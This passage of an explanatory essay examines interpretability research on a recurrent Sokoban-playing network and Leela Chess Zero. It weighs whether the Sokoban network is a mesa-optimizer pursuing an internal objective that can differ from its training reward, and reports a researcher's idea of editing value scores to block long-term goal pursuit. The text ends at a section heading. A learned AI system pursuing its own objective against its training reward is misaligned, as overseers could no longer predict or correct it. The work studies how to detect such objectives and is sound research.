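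The automatic labels had an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual ones. That is good enough to find most of the channels of each kind, but a substantial minority of labels disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the manual labels, since many of the descriptions are uncertain. The manual labels are one person's or one team's reading of the channels, so the score measures agreement with that reading and can't establish which set of labels is right.

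### Why a channel label is not a weight reading

Reading a channel is simpler than using a probe. The box-direction probe is a second model that combines 192 numbers at each square and may compute part of the answer itself. A path channel is a single number per square that the network already computes, so researchers can display it over the board. Kernels also connect directly to channels, whereas a probe's direction spans many of them.

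Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels with words such as "box" and "down" by comparing activations with recorded games, then tested the labels by changing activations. The claim that the network stores its plan in these channels therefore rests on activations rather than weights, for the first network as well as the other four.

Taufeeque and colleagues also confirmed the labels of the next-action channels by editing the activations and watching which way the agent moved. These channels lie close enough to the output that a researcher could try to trace the weights from them to the actions instead.

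## What was read from the Sokoban network's weights

Taufeeque and colleagues read weights where the picture of the level enters the network and between the path channels. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the path-channels paper, describes the network's method as a form of bidirectional search. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, stop at obstacles, shrink back from dead ends and compete where they cross. Some parts of this account depend much more than others on running the network.

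### From pixels to the first marks of a plan

The picture first passes through an encoder made of two convolutions with four-by-four kernels. Three-by-three kernels then carry the encoder's output to the gates of the recurrent layers. These three steps only multiply and add, with no nonlinear function, so they amount to a single larger kernel.

A row of pixels x is enough to show why. Suppose one kernel computes y(i) = u₀x(i) + u₁x(i+1) and the next computes z(i) = v₀y(i) + v₁y(i+1). Substituting the first into the second gives

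z(i) = u₀v₀x(i) + (u₁v₀ + u₀v₁)x(i+1) + u₁v₁x(i+2).

If the weights are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the combined kernel is (3, 7, 2). In general, kernels of widths a and b combine into one of width a + b − 1. The encoder's two kernels therefore combine into one of width 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and adding the gate kernel gives 7 + 3 − 1 = 9. The same holds vertically, so each combined kernel is nine by nine, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The combined kernels give exactly the same result as the separate steps, except near the edges of the picture. A ReLU between the steps would break this equivalence, because it would sometimes set y to zero.

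The encoder's weights are hard to interpret until they are combined with the gate kernels. If the encoder's channels were mixed differently and the gate kernels adjusted to undo the mixing, the network would compute the same thing, so a single encoder channel need not mean anything. The combined kernels map colors with known meanings directly to the gates. The agent is green, boxes are brown, targets are red, and blue is strong only on empty squares. Walls are black, so they add nothing to the sum, and a kernel can detect a wall only by the absence of what another kind of square would have added.

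Taufeeque and colleagues examined the combined kernels that feed the box-movement channels of the bottom layer. In a channel for pushes to the right, a box or the agent raises the values to its right, and a target raises the values to its left, because a box pushed right onto the target has to come from there. The channels for the other directions follow the same rule. The kernels thus start a route from both ends. In one of the channels for "right", however, the kernel marks only the squares that the agent and the boxes occupy. Many other combined kernels detect the agent or a target, sometimes from a few squares away.

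This is the closest result in the study to a pure weight reading. One could even partly guess the channel labels from the kernels. If boxes excite a channel on their right and targets excite it on their left, the channel probably has something to do with moving boxes right. Taufeeque and colleagues instead started from labels they already had. The kernels alone would not have shown whether the agent ever pushes a box along the marked squares or whether the channel only records that a target lies in that direction.

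### Choosing which kernels to read

Past the encoder, there are no colors to help interpret the kernels, and there are far more of them. Each of the three layers computes four quantities for each of its 32 channels, using 64 channels of earlier output, for a total of 24,576 kernels. The researchers ran the network to choose which kernels to examine.

They began with the four quantities, which are the gates f, i and o and the candidate for new memory. They replaced each with its average at the first tick of every move and measured the damage. Averaging f, which sets how much old memory the layer keeps, lowered performance by only 2.66%. Averaging i, o or the candidate left the network unable to solve a single level. Since averaging the old memory itself had cost about 21%, they treated it as a constant μ and worked with a simpler formula:

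output ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × candidate).

This is a reasonable starting point, but a 21% loss is not small, so the formula leaves out something the network needs on many levels. The researchers also found that f does matter in one place, the next-action channels, which use it to build up the signal for the chosen move.

To find a channel's important inputs, they ranked the other channels by the largest amount each added to it anywhere on the board. That amount is a weight multiplied by a recorded activation, so the ranking depends on which levels they ran.

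They then averaged the kernels that link channels with the same pair of labels, for example all those from "box right" to "box down". Both the labels and the offsets they used to align the kernels before comparing them came from activations. The averages look much tidier than the individual kernels. According to the captions of two plots of individual kernels from "box down" to "box down", many have the expected pattern, "but in most we do not" see it.

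An average kernel can still be useful. If three channels held the same values, their combined effect on a fourth would be three times the effect of their average kernel, however irregular the individual kernels were. But the "box down" channels hold different values. Some track the near future and others the distant future, some use negative values, and several are offset from the board. A "plan extension kernel" therefore summarizes how one group of channels acts on another, which is a weaker claim than that each kernel extends plans.

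The formula also multiplies terms together, so the sign of a single weight does not show which way it moves the output. For example, the network copies downward box pushes into downward agent moves, but the box channel marks a push with a negative value and the agent channel marks a move with a positive one. The kernels into the candidate and o are positive, and the kernel into i is negative. Suppose all these weights have size 1, the box channel holds −0.8, and μ is zero. The candidate and o are both tanh(−0.8) = −0.66, because o in this network can be negative, and i is 0.69. The output is −0.66 × tanh(0.69 × −0.66), which is about +0.28. A reader who saw only the positive weight into the candidate would have expected a negative output.

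### Extending a route

Linear plan-extension kernels continue a route in the same direction. For the "right" channels, forward extension marks the square to the right of an already active one, because a box pushed right arrives there. Backward extension marks the square to the left, where the box could have come from.

A simplified version fits in one row of seven squares, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The encoder holds the "right" channel at 1 on square 2, where the box starts, and on square 6, from which the last push must come. At each step, every other square receives half the value of its left neighbor (forward extension) plus half the value of its right neighbor (backward extension):

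| Step | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet on square 4 at the second step, and squares 3 to 5 then rise toward 1. The rule alone would also give 0.5 to each of squares 1 and 7. The table shows them at 0 because the next part of the mechanism cancels that spillover.

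Turn kernels pass activation from one direction to another. A box pushed right from row 3, column 3 arrives in column 4, where its next push might be down. It might also have reached column 3 by a push down from row 2. The turn kernel from "right" to "down" therefore marks the squares to the right of and above the active square, so a single kernel handles turns whether the path is growing forward or backward.

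The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues take this to mean that routes continue straight where possible and turn mainly when an obstacle blocks them. The channels for the agent's own movement also have linear kernels, which extend the paths the agent has to walk to get behind a box.

Once the channels have labels, all of this follows from the weights, including the preference for straight routes. In the abstract of the final version, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", meaning part of the rules for how a move changes the board. The kernels contain the change in position that a push produces. They are only part of the model because whether the push is possible also depends on walls, other boxes and whether the agent can reach the side of the box it must push from.

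### Stopping at obstacles and erasing finished moves

The network stops a route from continuing through a target or a wall by adding negative values at those places and at squares next to boxes. Some of these values come directly from the encoder, and others from channels that mark fixed features such as targets. In the row above, adding −0.5 at squares 1 and 7 would be enough.

The researchers demonstrated this on one small level with a channel for pushes to the right. They applied the forward and backward kernels to the channel's finished route and found that the result extended past both ends. They then showed that the encoder and two target channels subtract at roughly those places. The demonstration combines weights with recorded activations. The encoder's contribution is the easiest to confirm without running the network, because the sign of its weights for target red or box brown can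 be read directly.

Similar encoder kernels remove finished moves from the plan. When the agent or a box arrives on a new square, the new image activates kernels whose output has the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the mark for the move just made. The same subtraction keeps the route from growing back behind the box. This explains a disappearance that had only been observed in the activations, and it doesn't require a separate record of which moves the agent has completed.

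### Pruning dead ends

When a route hits a wall before it connects, the path channels become negative at the wall, and the extension kernels carry these negative values along the route just as they carry positive ones.

Suppose the rule from the seven-square row applies to four squares between a wall, held at −1, and the healthy end of a route, held at +1. Each square takes the average of its two neighbors, so the four settle at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The two squares nearest the wall are negative and drop out of the plan, while the other two remain. If the wall were held at 0 instead, the squares would settle at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the whole dead end would stay in the plan. This agrees with the final abstract, which reports that the negative values remove the last few steps of a route and let another one emerge.

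The weights and the arithmetic are enough to establish that the kernels pass on negative values, because a kernel multiplies whatever it receives. Taufeeque and colleagues had to run the network to find out whether walls produce negative values large enough to matter, and whether this is why the network abandons routes.

Their main example is a level of 20 by 20 squares. A route grows backward from the target and reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. It first goes straight, because linear kernels are stronger, but it reaches a wall, turns and then reaches another wall. A negative value appears there and spreads back along the route, weakening the activation at the junction. The route then turns at the junction instead and eventually meets the route from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network did not backtrack, and its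 plan went straight through the wall. In the slides of their talk, Taufeeque and colleagues summarize this as the agent ignoring the wall, but the example shows the plan ignoring it, and the agent cannot walk through walls.

The researchers repeated the intervention on moves from 512 levels, selecting cases where a square's planned activation fell by more than half in one step just after a neighboring square's value had turned negative. They then made the neighbor's value positive and counted a success if the planned activation no longer fell. This worked in 85.1% of cases (±5 percentage points) for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3) for short-term channels.

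The figure for long-term channels is good evidence that negative neighbors cause most of these drops. For short-term channels, the intervention failed about half the time. The researchers point out that short-term channels also turn negative when two directions compete or when the network avoids a push that would get a box stuck, and they expect a higher figure without such cases. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. The test included only drops that already had a negative neighbor, so the percentages do not measure how many abandoned routes the mechanism accounts for. It also counted a change in the plan's activations as success, without checking whether the agent then chose a different move.

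### Choosing between directions

A box may have two possible routes that start in different directions. The average kernels between short-term channels for different directions are negative at the square itself, so activity in one direction's channels lowers activity in the others. The kernel from each direction to itself is positive. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism winner-takes-all.

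Suppose that on the box's square, "down" has a value of 0.6 and "right" has a value of 0.5. At each step, a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other's old value, kept between 0 and 1. After one step the values are 0.4 and 0.15, and after two they are 0.45 and 0. "Down" then grows to 1 because "right" is no longer reducing it. If the weights between the two directions were zero, both would grow to 1 and the conflict would remain.

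The averages also show, without any need to watch the network play, that "down" should win a tie with "right", because the weight from "down" to itself is larger than the weight from "right" to itself. In the example, if both directions start at 0.5 and the weight for "down" is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the first step gives 0.3 for "down" and 0.25 for "right", and the gap then widens.

To test the mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes from the box to the target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels almost at once with similar strength. Within about two steps, the down-first route suppressed the other, as expected from the tie-breaking weights. When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

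Zeroing kernels tests a weight reading more directly than zeroing channels, because it removes only the connections in question and leaves the channels' other connections intact. But the evidence still comes from an intervention, which changed what the network computed on one level made for the test. The researchers do not report how often the network needs these kernels on ordinary levels.

Long-term channels do not compete, so they can store a later move. The researchers also studied squares where a push right comes before a push down, and worked out how the gates pass the later move to a short-term channel. A long-term "down" channel supports the short-term "down" channel throughout, via o. Until the push right happens, the short-term "right" channel keeps i nearly closed, so the short-term "down" channel stays inactive. After the push, i opens and the short-term "down" channel becomes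 active. The researchers read the signs of these influences from the kernels, but found the order of events by averaging recorded contributions over many squares.

The kernels contain a local rule, the same at every square, that can make one route suppress another. Earlier drawings of decoded routes had left open whether such a rule could do this. Finding the rule does not settle whether this competition amounts to assigning values to plans.

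### The pattern during training and in other copies

The researchers also followed the winner-takes-all pattern through training, using saved copies of the network. Their score compares d, the average weight from a direction to itself, with c, the average weight from a direction to the others:

score = (d − c) / (|d| + |c|).

The pattern appears by 19 million training steps, about 1% of the 2 billion total. In the earlier probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time emerges within the first 70 million steps. The network may therefore acquire the mechanism before the behavior.

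The score is too generous for that. Whenever d is positive and c is negative, d − c equals |d| + |c|, and the score is exactly +1. Weights of 1 and −1 give +1, but so do weights of 0.001 and −0.001, which would have almost no effect on the network:

(0.001 − (−0.001)) / (0.001 + 0.001) = 1.

Weights of 2 and 0.5 differ by far more but give a score of only 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. If each average were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the score would be +1 a quarter of the time by chance. A high score early in training therefore shows that the signs are in the right order. Showing that one direction can suppress another would require checking the sizes of the weights or repeating the experiment with zeroed kernels on the early copies. The score also depends on which channels count as "down" or "right", and a label that fits a channel in the finished network may not have fit it after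 19 million steps.

Labels matter just as much for comparing kernels across separately trained networks, such as the five that FAR AI released. Averaging the kernels of another network requires labels for its channels, and a substantial minority of the automatic labels disagree with the manual ones. Suppose the true weights are +1 within a direction and −1 between directions, but a quarter of the channels labeled "down" really follow "right". The average within the "down" group falls to 0.25, and the average between that group and a correctly labeled "right" group rises to −0.5. Both averages are much weaker, but the score is still +1. So the signs of the averages can stay the same even when some labels are wrong, but a weak average in another network could result from either weak kernels or wrong labels.

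### Stronger kernels for larger levels

The researchers found the 15-by-15 limit on zigzag levels by running the network on larger and larger ones, and they had not predicted it from what they read in the weights. The network also fails on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of the 20-by-20 level with the dead end.

The activations suggested the reason. On the largest version, the values in the box-movement channels faded as the route got longer, and the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training levels are only ten squares across, so the kernels never had to extend a route much farther during training. If 90% of the value carried over from each square to the next, about 21% would be left after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40.

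Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that feed each recurrent layer from the layer below and from its own earlier output, and left the encoder's kernels as they were. The appendix reports these results for a factor of 1.2:

| Level | Original network | Kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | Solved up to 15 × 15 | Solved up to 25 × 25 |
| Dead-end level | Solved at 20 × 20, not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 | Solved up to 40 × 40 |

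The main text of the paper's current version instead gives 1.4 as the factor that worked. But in the appendix, a factor of 1.4 fails on the 40-by-40 level, where the plan gets stuck in a loop and cannot backtrack, and activations elsewhere change rapidly and at random. The figure of 1.2 is better supported, because the appendix names the levels and sizes that go with it.

Because the signal passes through the same kernels repeatedly, one would expect only a narrow range of factors to be useful. In the simplified case, where the signal keeps 90% of its strength per square, a factor of 1.2 raises that to 108%, so the route no longer fades. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 126%, and mistaken routes grow quickly along with good ones. Even with the smaller factor, the plan fades again on much larger levels.

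The experiment supports the claim that fading limits the length of the network's routes, but it gives weaker evidence about which kernels are responsible. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels, the edit the researchers' account most directly suggests, worked less well than multiplying all the kernels between channels. Channels outside the plan may therefore need strengthening too, perhaps because the signals that stop routes or choose between them must grow along with the path signals.

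All of these runs also used the 135-parameter probe that replaces the network's last layers on large boards. The probe picks the same action as the original network about 78% of the time on medium levels, so it could have caused some of the failures on large levels. It cannot explain the improvement, because the runs before and after the kernel change used the same probe.

### Does the analysis cover every input?

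Taufeeque and colleagues write that weight-level analysis "applies to all inputs", unlike explanations that hold only for one prompt.

For a single kernel this is correct, and it holds for the merged encoder kernels too, apart from the edges of the board.

The weights alone don't establish the algorithm, and the zigzag levels show this most clearly. The kernels and their individual contributions are the same on a 15-by-15 level as on a 16-by-16 one, but "the network extends routes until they connect" is true only of the smaller level. Predicting this requires knowing how strong the activations are by the time they reach the far end, which the researchers learned by running the network.

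The account also depends on findings from particular levels. The channel labels describe how the channels behave in recorded games. The researchers treated the old memory as a constant based on average damage across a set of levels, so the simplified formula may fail on a level where that memory matters. They also ranked inputs by their largest contribution, which could miss a kernel that matters only in an unusual position.

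The account also leaves some of the network's behavior on ordinary levels unexplained. Besides the agent's switching between boxes, the researchers cannot explain why routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, which happens only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. They also don't know why slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change which route the network picks, even when it doesn't affect which route is best.

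This sensitivity to small changes is the hardest result to reconcile with a claim about all inputs. The kernels are known and the two levels are nearly identical, yet the account does not predict that the network will choose differently on them. The cause may lie in the 21 channels without labels. The researchers dismiss these channels in their table, but in the main text they grant that the activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. The kernels for these channels are as available as the others, but without labels nobody can tell what they contribute to a plan.

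One could test how much the account covers by writing it as a program that uses only the labeled channels and averaged kernels, then counting how often the program chooses the same routes as the network on new levels. The researchers tried to write out the network's causal structure by hand but did not succeed.

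## Whether the Sokoban network has an objective of its own

Taufeeque and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from these mechanisms. They write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", citing the network's planning process and what they call its learned value function. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. This is the strongest claim about goals in the maze, Sokoban and chess studies.

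### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

The terms mesa-optimizer and mesa-objective come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. If the trained network also searches this way, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training reward but not the mesa-objective, which only has to have led to good scores on the training levels.

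Good play can't show that a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has one, which is trivially to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective has to be in active use inside the system, so identifying one requires evidence from the internals. They assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

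Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. In their slides, they define it as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. Neither description requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. But they also define search there as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, so the network still needs one.

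### The number the researchers hoped to find

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the paper's authors, had a specific idea of what that criterion would look like. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, an early talk about the project, Garriga-Alonso proposed that the network contains candidate plans and evaluations of how good each one is, and that probes could detect them.

The idea comes up again in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* (Filan, 2025), an interview from January 2025, before the weight analysis. Garriga-Alonso had expected a planner to consider several possible futures, score each by how desirable its outcome is, and act on the one with the highest score. Even if researchers didn't understand how the network represents the futures or computes the scores, they could still recognize the step that picks the highest score. They could then perhaps set the scores to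 zero to prevent the network from pursuing long-term goals. Filan objected that scoring actions doesn't make a goal long-term, since an agent could give a high score to waving its left arm. By the time of the interview, Garriga-Alonso was already less sure that planning would look like this.

No one has found such a list of numbers in the Sokoban network. The argument that it has a value function is based instead on the strength of the activations in its path channels.

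### From path strength to value

Boxes and targets start routes with strong activations, obstacles send negative values back along them, and the network selects the strongest route. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the backward spread to the way a chess program passes the value of a position back to the moves that lead there. A wall at the end of a route weakens the squares before it, just as a bad outcome at the end of a line of play makes its first move less attractive. They conclude that the activations represent the plan and also work like a value function, with the winner-takes-all kernels selecting the plan of highest value.

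Taufeeque and colleagues concede that the comparison with a search program is imperfect. A search program can give a whole plan one score, but in this network the squares along a route can have different activations, which influence one another in both directions. The learned values also leave out part of the training reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the researchers found that the path channels do not represent the length of a plan. They call this difference benign.

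It does matter for the comparison with a value function. Suppose one box remains, so that pushing it onto the target earns 1 point for the box and 10 for the level. If we ignore the walking between pushes, a route of n pushes is worth

value = 11 − 0.1n.

A route of 7 pushes is then worth 10.3, and a route of 13 is worth 9.7. A value function that matched the training reward would always rank the shorter route higher.

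The network's value head may take route length into account, since it probably counts active squares in the path channels. But the architecture prevents it from selecting a route, whatever the weights are, because it comes after the recurrent layers and sends nothing back to them.

### When the longer route wins

The network usually finds the shortest route for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this was a side effect of how routes grow. If a route gains one square from each end at every update, a 7-square gap closes in four updates and a 13-square gap in seven. The shorter route connects first and suppresses the longer one, without the network comparing their lengths.

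To test this, the researchers built a level with two routes from a box to a target, of lengths 13 and 7. They wrote nearly all of each route into the network's starting activations and let the network finish them.

| Squares missing from the route of length 13 | Squares missing from the route of length 7 | Route the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Length 13 |
| 3 | 2 | Length 7 |

When the two routes had equal gaps to fill in, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and suppressed the other. The researchers attribute the stronger activation to the linear extension kernels. The longer route lost when they gave it one more square to fill in.

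They conclude that the network's "true value in this case" is to pick the valid plan that is closer to the target, rather than the shorter plan. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the choice depends on which route connects first. That explains the second result but not the first, where the gaps were equal and the strength of the activations determined the choice.

The experiment is good evidence that the network does not always compare the lengths of finished routes. The search algorithm A* compares complete paths by their actual length, so it would have chosen the path of length 7 over the path of length 13 in both cases. The result also fits an observation by Bush and colleagues, whose network sometimes kept its old route after they opened a shorter route by removing a wall.

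The test is much weaker evidence about what the network values. A rule that lets the strongest signal suppress the others would produce both results, whether or not the signal stands for anything good. The test also used a single level. The network's weights favor some directions over others in a tie, so the longer route may have won partly because of its direction. Repeating the test on a mirrored copy of the level could check this. The researchers also planted the routes almost complete, which bypassed any fading that would have weakened the longer one as it grew. In ordinary play, such fading could still weaken longer routes.

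### Where the word "value" comes from

The steps of the argument rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The path channels hold planned moves | Activation readings, confirmed by interventions |
| Boxes and targets start routes | Weight reading of the merged encoder kernels, using channel labels |
| Kernels carry positive and negative values along a route | Weight reading, using channel labels |
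| Negative values at walls make the network abandon routes | Activation readings and interventions |
| The stronger direction suppresses the weaker | Weight reading, with an intervention on one level |
| Route length does not decide the choice | Intervention on one level |
| The strength of a route is its value | Interpretation of all of the above |

The weights contribute a good deal to this argument by showing how numbers spread, cancel and compete, but they don't show that those numbers represent "value". One could call the same numbers "confidence that this route connects" or "readiness to push here", and every kernel would fit either description equally well. Running the network doesn't settle which description is right either, because in Sokoban they nearly always agree. Every target is worth the same, so a route that connects is usually also worth taking.

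A different reward could separate value from confidence. Researchers could train a network on levels where red targets earn 1 point and yellow ones earn 5, then give it equally easy routes to one target of each color. If the route to the yellow target had stronger activations, and weakening them made the agent choose red, "value" would be a better name than "confidence" for what the activations represent. If both routes had equally strong activations and something else decided between them, the path channels would not be where the network represents value.

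### How the claim changed

The team already called the network a mesa-optimizer when releasing it in 2024, although the team's own study that year concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare plans by their value. One reader asked at the time whether the network used the extra thinking time to search or only to compute more complicated features of the board, as a deeper network would. Later work partly answers this by showing that routes grow and disappear during that time, but a reader who wants evidence that plans are scored against an objective could still ask the question.

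The 2025 version of the path-channels paper had "value function" in its title. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has a different title, and its abstract describes the algorithm as "planning-like" and mentions neither a value function nor mesa-optimizers. In the slides for their 2026 talk, Taufeeque and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function", and on the next line they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". They had become more cautious about the value function, but not about the claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which depends on it.

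### An objective, or a rule for joining routes

The claim is easiest to defend if the objective is simple, such as joining each box to a target by a route the box can follow. The network starts routes at the targets, extends them by rules that match the game, drops those that are blocked and acts on the ones that remain. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't require a separate part that scores finished plans, and a score can be as crude as pass or fail. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, tries routes in order of length and checks only whether each one reaches the goal, stopping at the first that does. On this view, both planted routes passed, and speed and strength only determined which one the network followed.

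The planted routes even support this defense. Someone who only watched the agent play would conclude that it prefers short routes, but the experiment suggests that its internal criterion is something else. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the mesa-objective partly to allow for a criterion that differs from the training reward in this way.

But an objective function should give the same plan the same score every time. The network completed the same two routes in both runs, yet which one won depended on how many squares were missing at the start. So the activations that decided the outcome depended on how the routes had been completed, and no fixed ranking of the finished routes can explain both results. A pass-or-fail objective avoids this problem, but then the strength of the path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call value, is only a tie-breaker between passing routes. No one has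 found a part of the network that checks whether a route passes, either. A route survives if its ends meet and nothing suppresses it.

If a pass-or-fail objective counts, much simpler networks would also qualify. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about the work at FAR AI that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network trained to color in the path between two points in a maze. Its output at successive steps suggests that it marks dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spreads both signals through the corridors. At a junction, the spreading stops until all but one of the branches have filled. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers.

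Garriga-Alonso told Filan that Sokoban should be different from a maze because a maze has so few states. In a maze with one traveler, only the traveler's position changes, and the network can have an activation for every position. An open eight-by-eight Sokoban board allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, but the network has only 9,600 output activations, so it can't represent every arrangement separately.

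The mechanisms found so far mostly deal with the maze-like part of Sokoban, using activations for each square to connect one box to one target. Sokoban is harder than a maze because the boxes get in each other's way, so the agent has to choose which one to move first, and the known mechanisms don't explain that choice. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network plans routes, but does not establish that it has an explicit objective. The best place to look for one is probably the choice between boxes, where two plans can each have valid routes but only one order solves the level. If researchers found activations there that ranked the orders, and could make the agent choose another order by editing them, they would have something close to the number Garriga-Alonso first hoped to find.

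## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues claim less about Leela than Taufeeque and colleagues claim about the Sokoban network. They argue that Leela represents some of the moves it would play later and uses them to choose its current move, but not that it has an objective. In an online post about the project, Jenner expected any search in Leela to depend on chess-specific rules of thumb, and noted that such a search could work without the network representing the aim of winning.

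Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the tree search, so any look-ahead they found must happen inside the network. The network receives one position, runs once and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

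Leela's network learned to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, whereas the Sokoban networks learned only from rewards. But training adjusted Leela's network only according to its outputs, so it did not determine how the network computes them.

### How squares and moves are connected

The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and it represents every square with 768 activations. In each layer, the heads move information between squares, and a small feedforward network then processes each square separately.

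For each square, the input includes which piece stands on it, a few general facts such as castling rights, and a fixed code of 64 zeros and ones. The code marks the squares that some type of piece could reach from that square in one move. For the corner square a1, it marks 23 squares: 14 that a rook could reach, 7 that a bishop could reach and 2 that a knight could reach. The designers built part of the geometry of chess into the network this way, but the code does not show which type of piece can reach which square, so the network still had to learn that.

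The output also has a fixed connection to squares. The policy head is the last part of the network, and it turns the final activations at each square into two new lists of numbers. One list, a, describes the square as the start of a move, and the other, b, describes it as the end. The score of a move from square s to square t is

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A function called softmax then converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1. The score of a knight move to g6 therefore depends only on the final activations at the knight's square and at g6.

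The architecture implies that the network must gather information about the current move on that move's two squares by the last layer. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might store future moves on those moves' squares in earlier layers. The architecture does not require this, so they had to test it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse substitutes for the attention and feedforward layers of a newer Leela network. These substitutes break each layer's computation into features, which the researchers then removed individually from the network's activations. Over 1,000 random positions, the features that affected the chosen move were increasingly concentrated on the move's start and end squares in deeper layers, as the network's wiring implies. These interventions concern the move about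 to be played, not later ones.

### One line of play or several

The paper counts each player's turn as one move. In its main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates on the third move by moving a rook to h4. Leela looks ahead in this position if it represents the rook move before playing the knight move and that representation helps it choose the knight move.

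Jenner uses "search" to mean look-ahead that also compares different lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching, for example by examining one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falling back on a move that generally looks safe.

The definition also leaves open how the network looks ahead. In Filan's (2024) interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described two possibilities that the experiments do not distinguish. The network might work backward from a promising checkmate to the moves that prepare it, or it might evaluate several first moves by the best follow-up to each.

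### Puzzles chosen by behavior

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They then filtered the puzzles by the probabilities that Leela and a much weaker convolutional network gave to the moves in this line. The weaker network had 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela.

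| Moves in the best line | Network | Condition for keeping the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| All of the player's own moves | Weak network | At most 10% for each |
| All of the player's own moves | Leela | At least 50% for each |
| The opponent's first reply | Weak network | At least 50% |

The first two conditions select puzzles that Leela solves and the weak network does not. The third selects puzzles where the opponent's reply is fairly obvious, so there is one clear third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, met all three conditions.

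All three conditions are behavioral checks that don't involve Leela's internal activations, so they could not have guaranteed that the activations on any particular square would matter. But they do limit what the results can show. An average over these puzzles does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, and Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim it does so in every position. The weak network's failure also does not prove that a puzzle requires look-ahead, since a network 280 times larger can recognize many more patterns.

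The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves end on the same square, from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects the researchers report are generally stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%.

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because a solved puzzle has one correct line to look for inside the network. When Leela fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later found signs of look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

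According to the paper, the researchers did not tune the filter's thresholds on their interpretability results. But according to Jenner's post, they first worked with a broader set of puzzles, where the effects were noisy and often small, and the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded puzzles a weak network could solve. The decision to use such a filter therefore depended partly on the results, even if the thresholds did not. This would matter a great deal for a claim about how often Leela looks ahead, but it matters little for the claim that it sometimes does.

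### Patching the square of a later move

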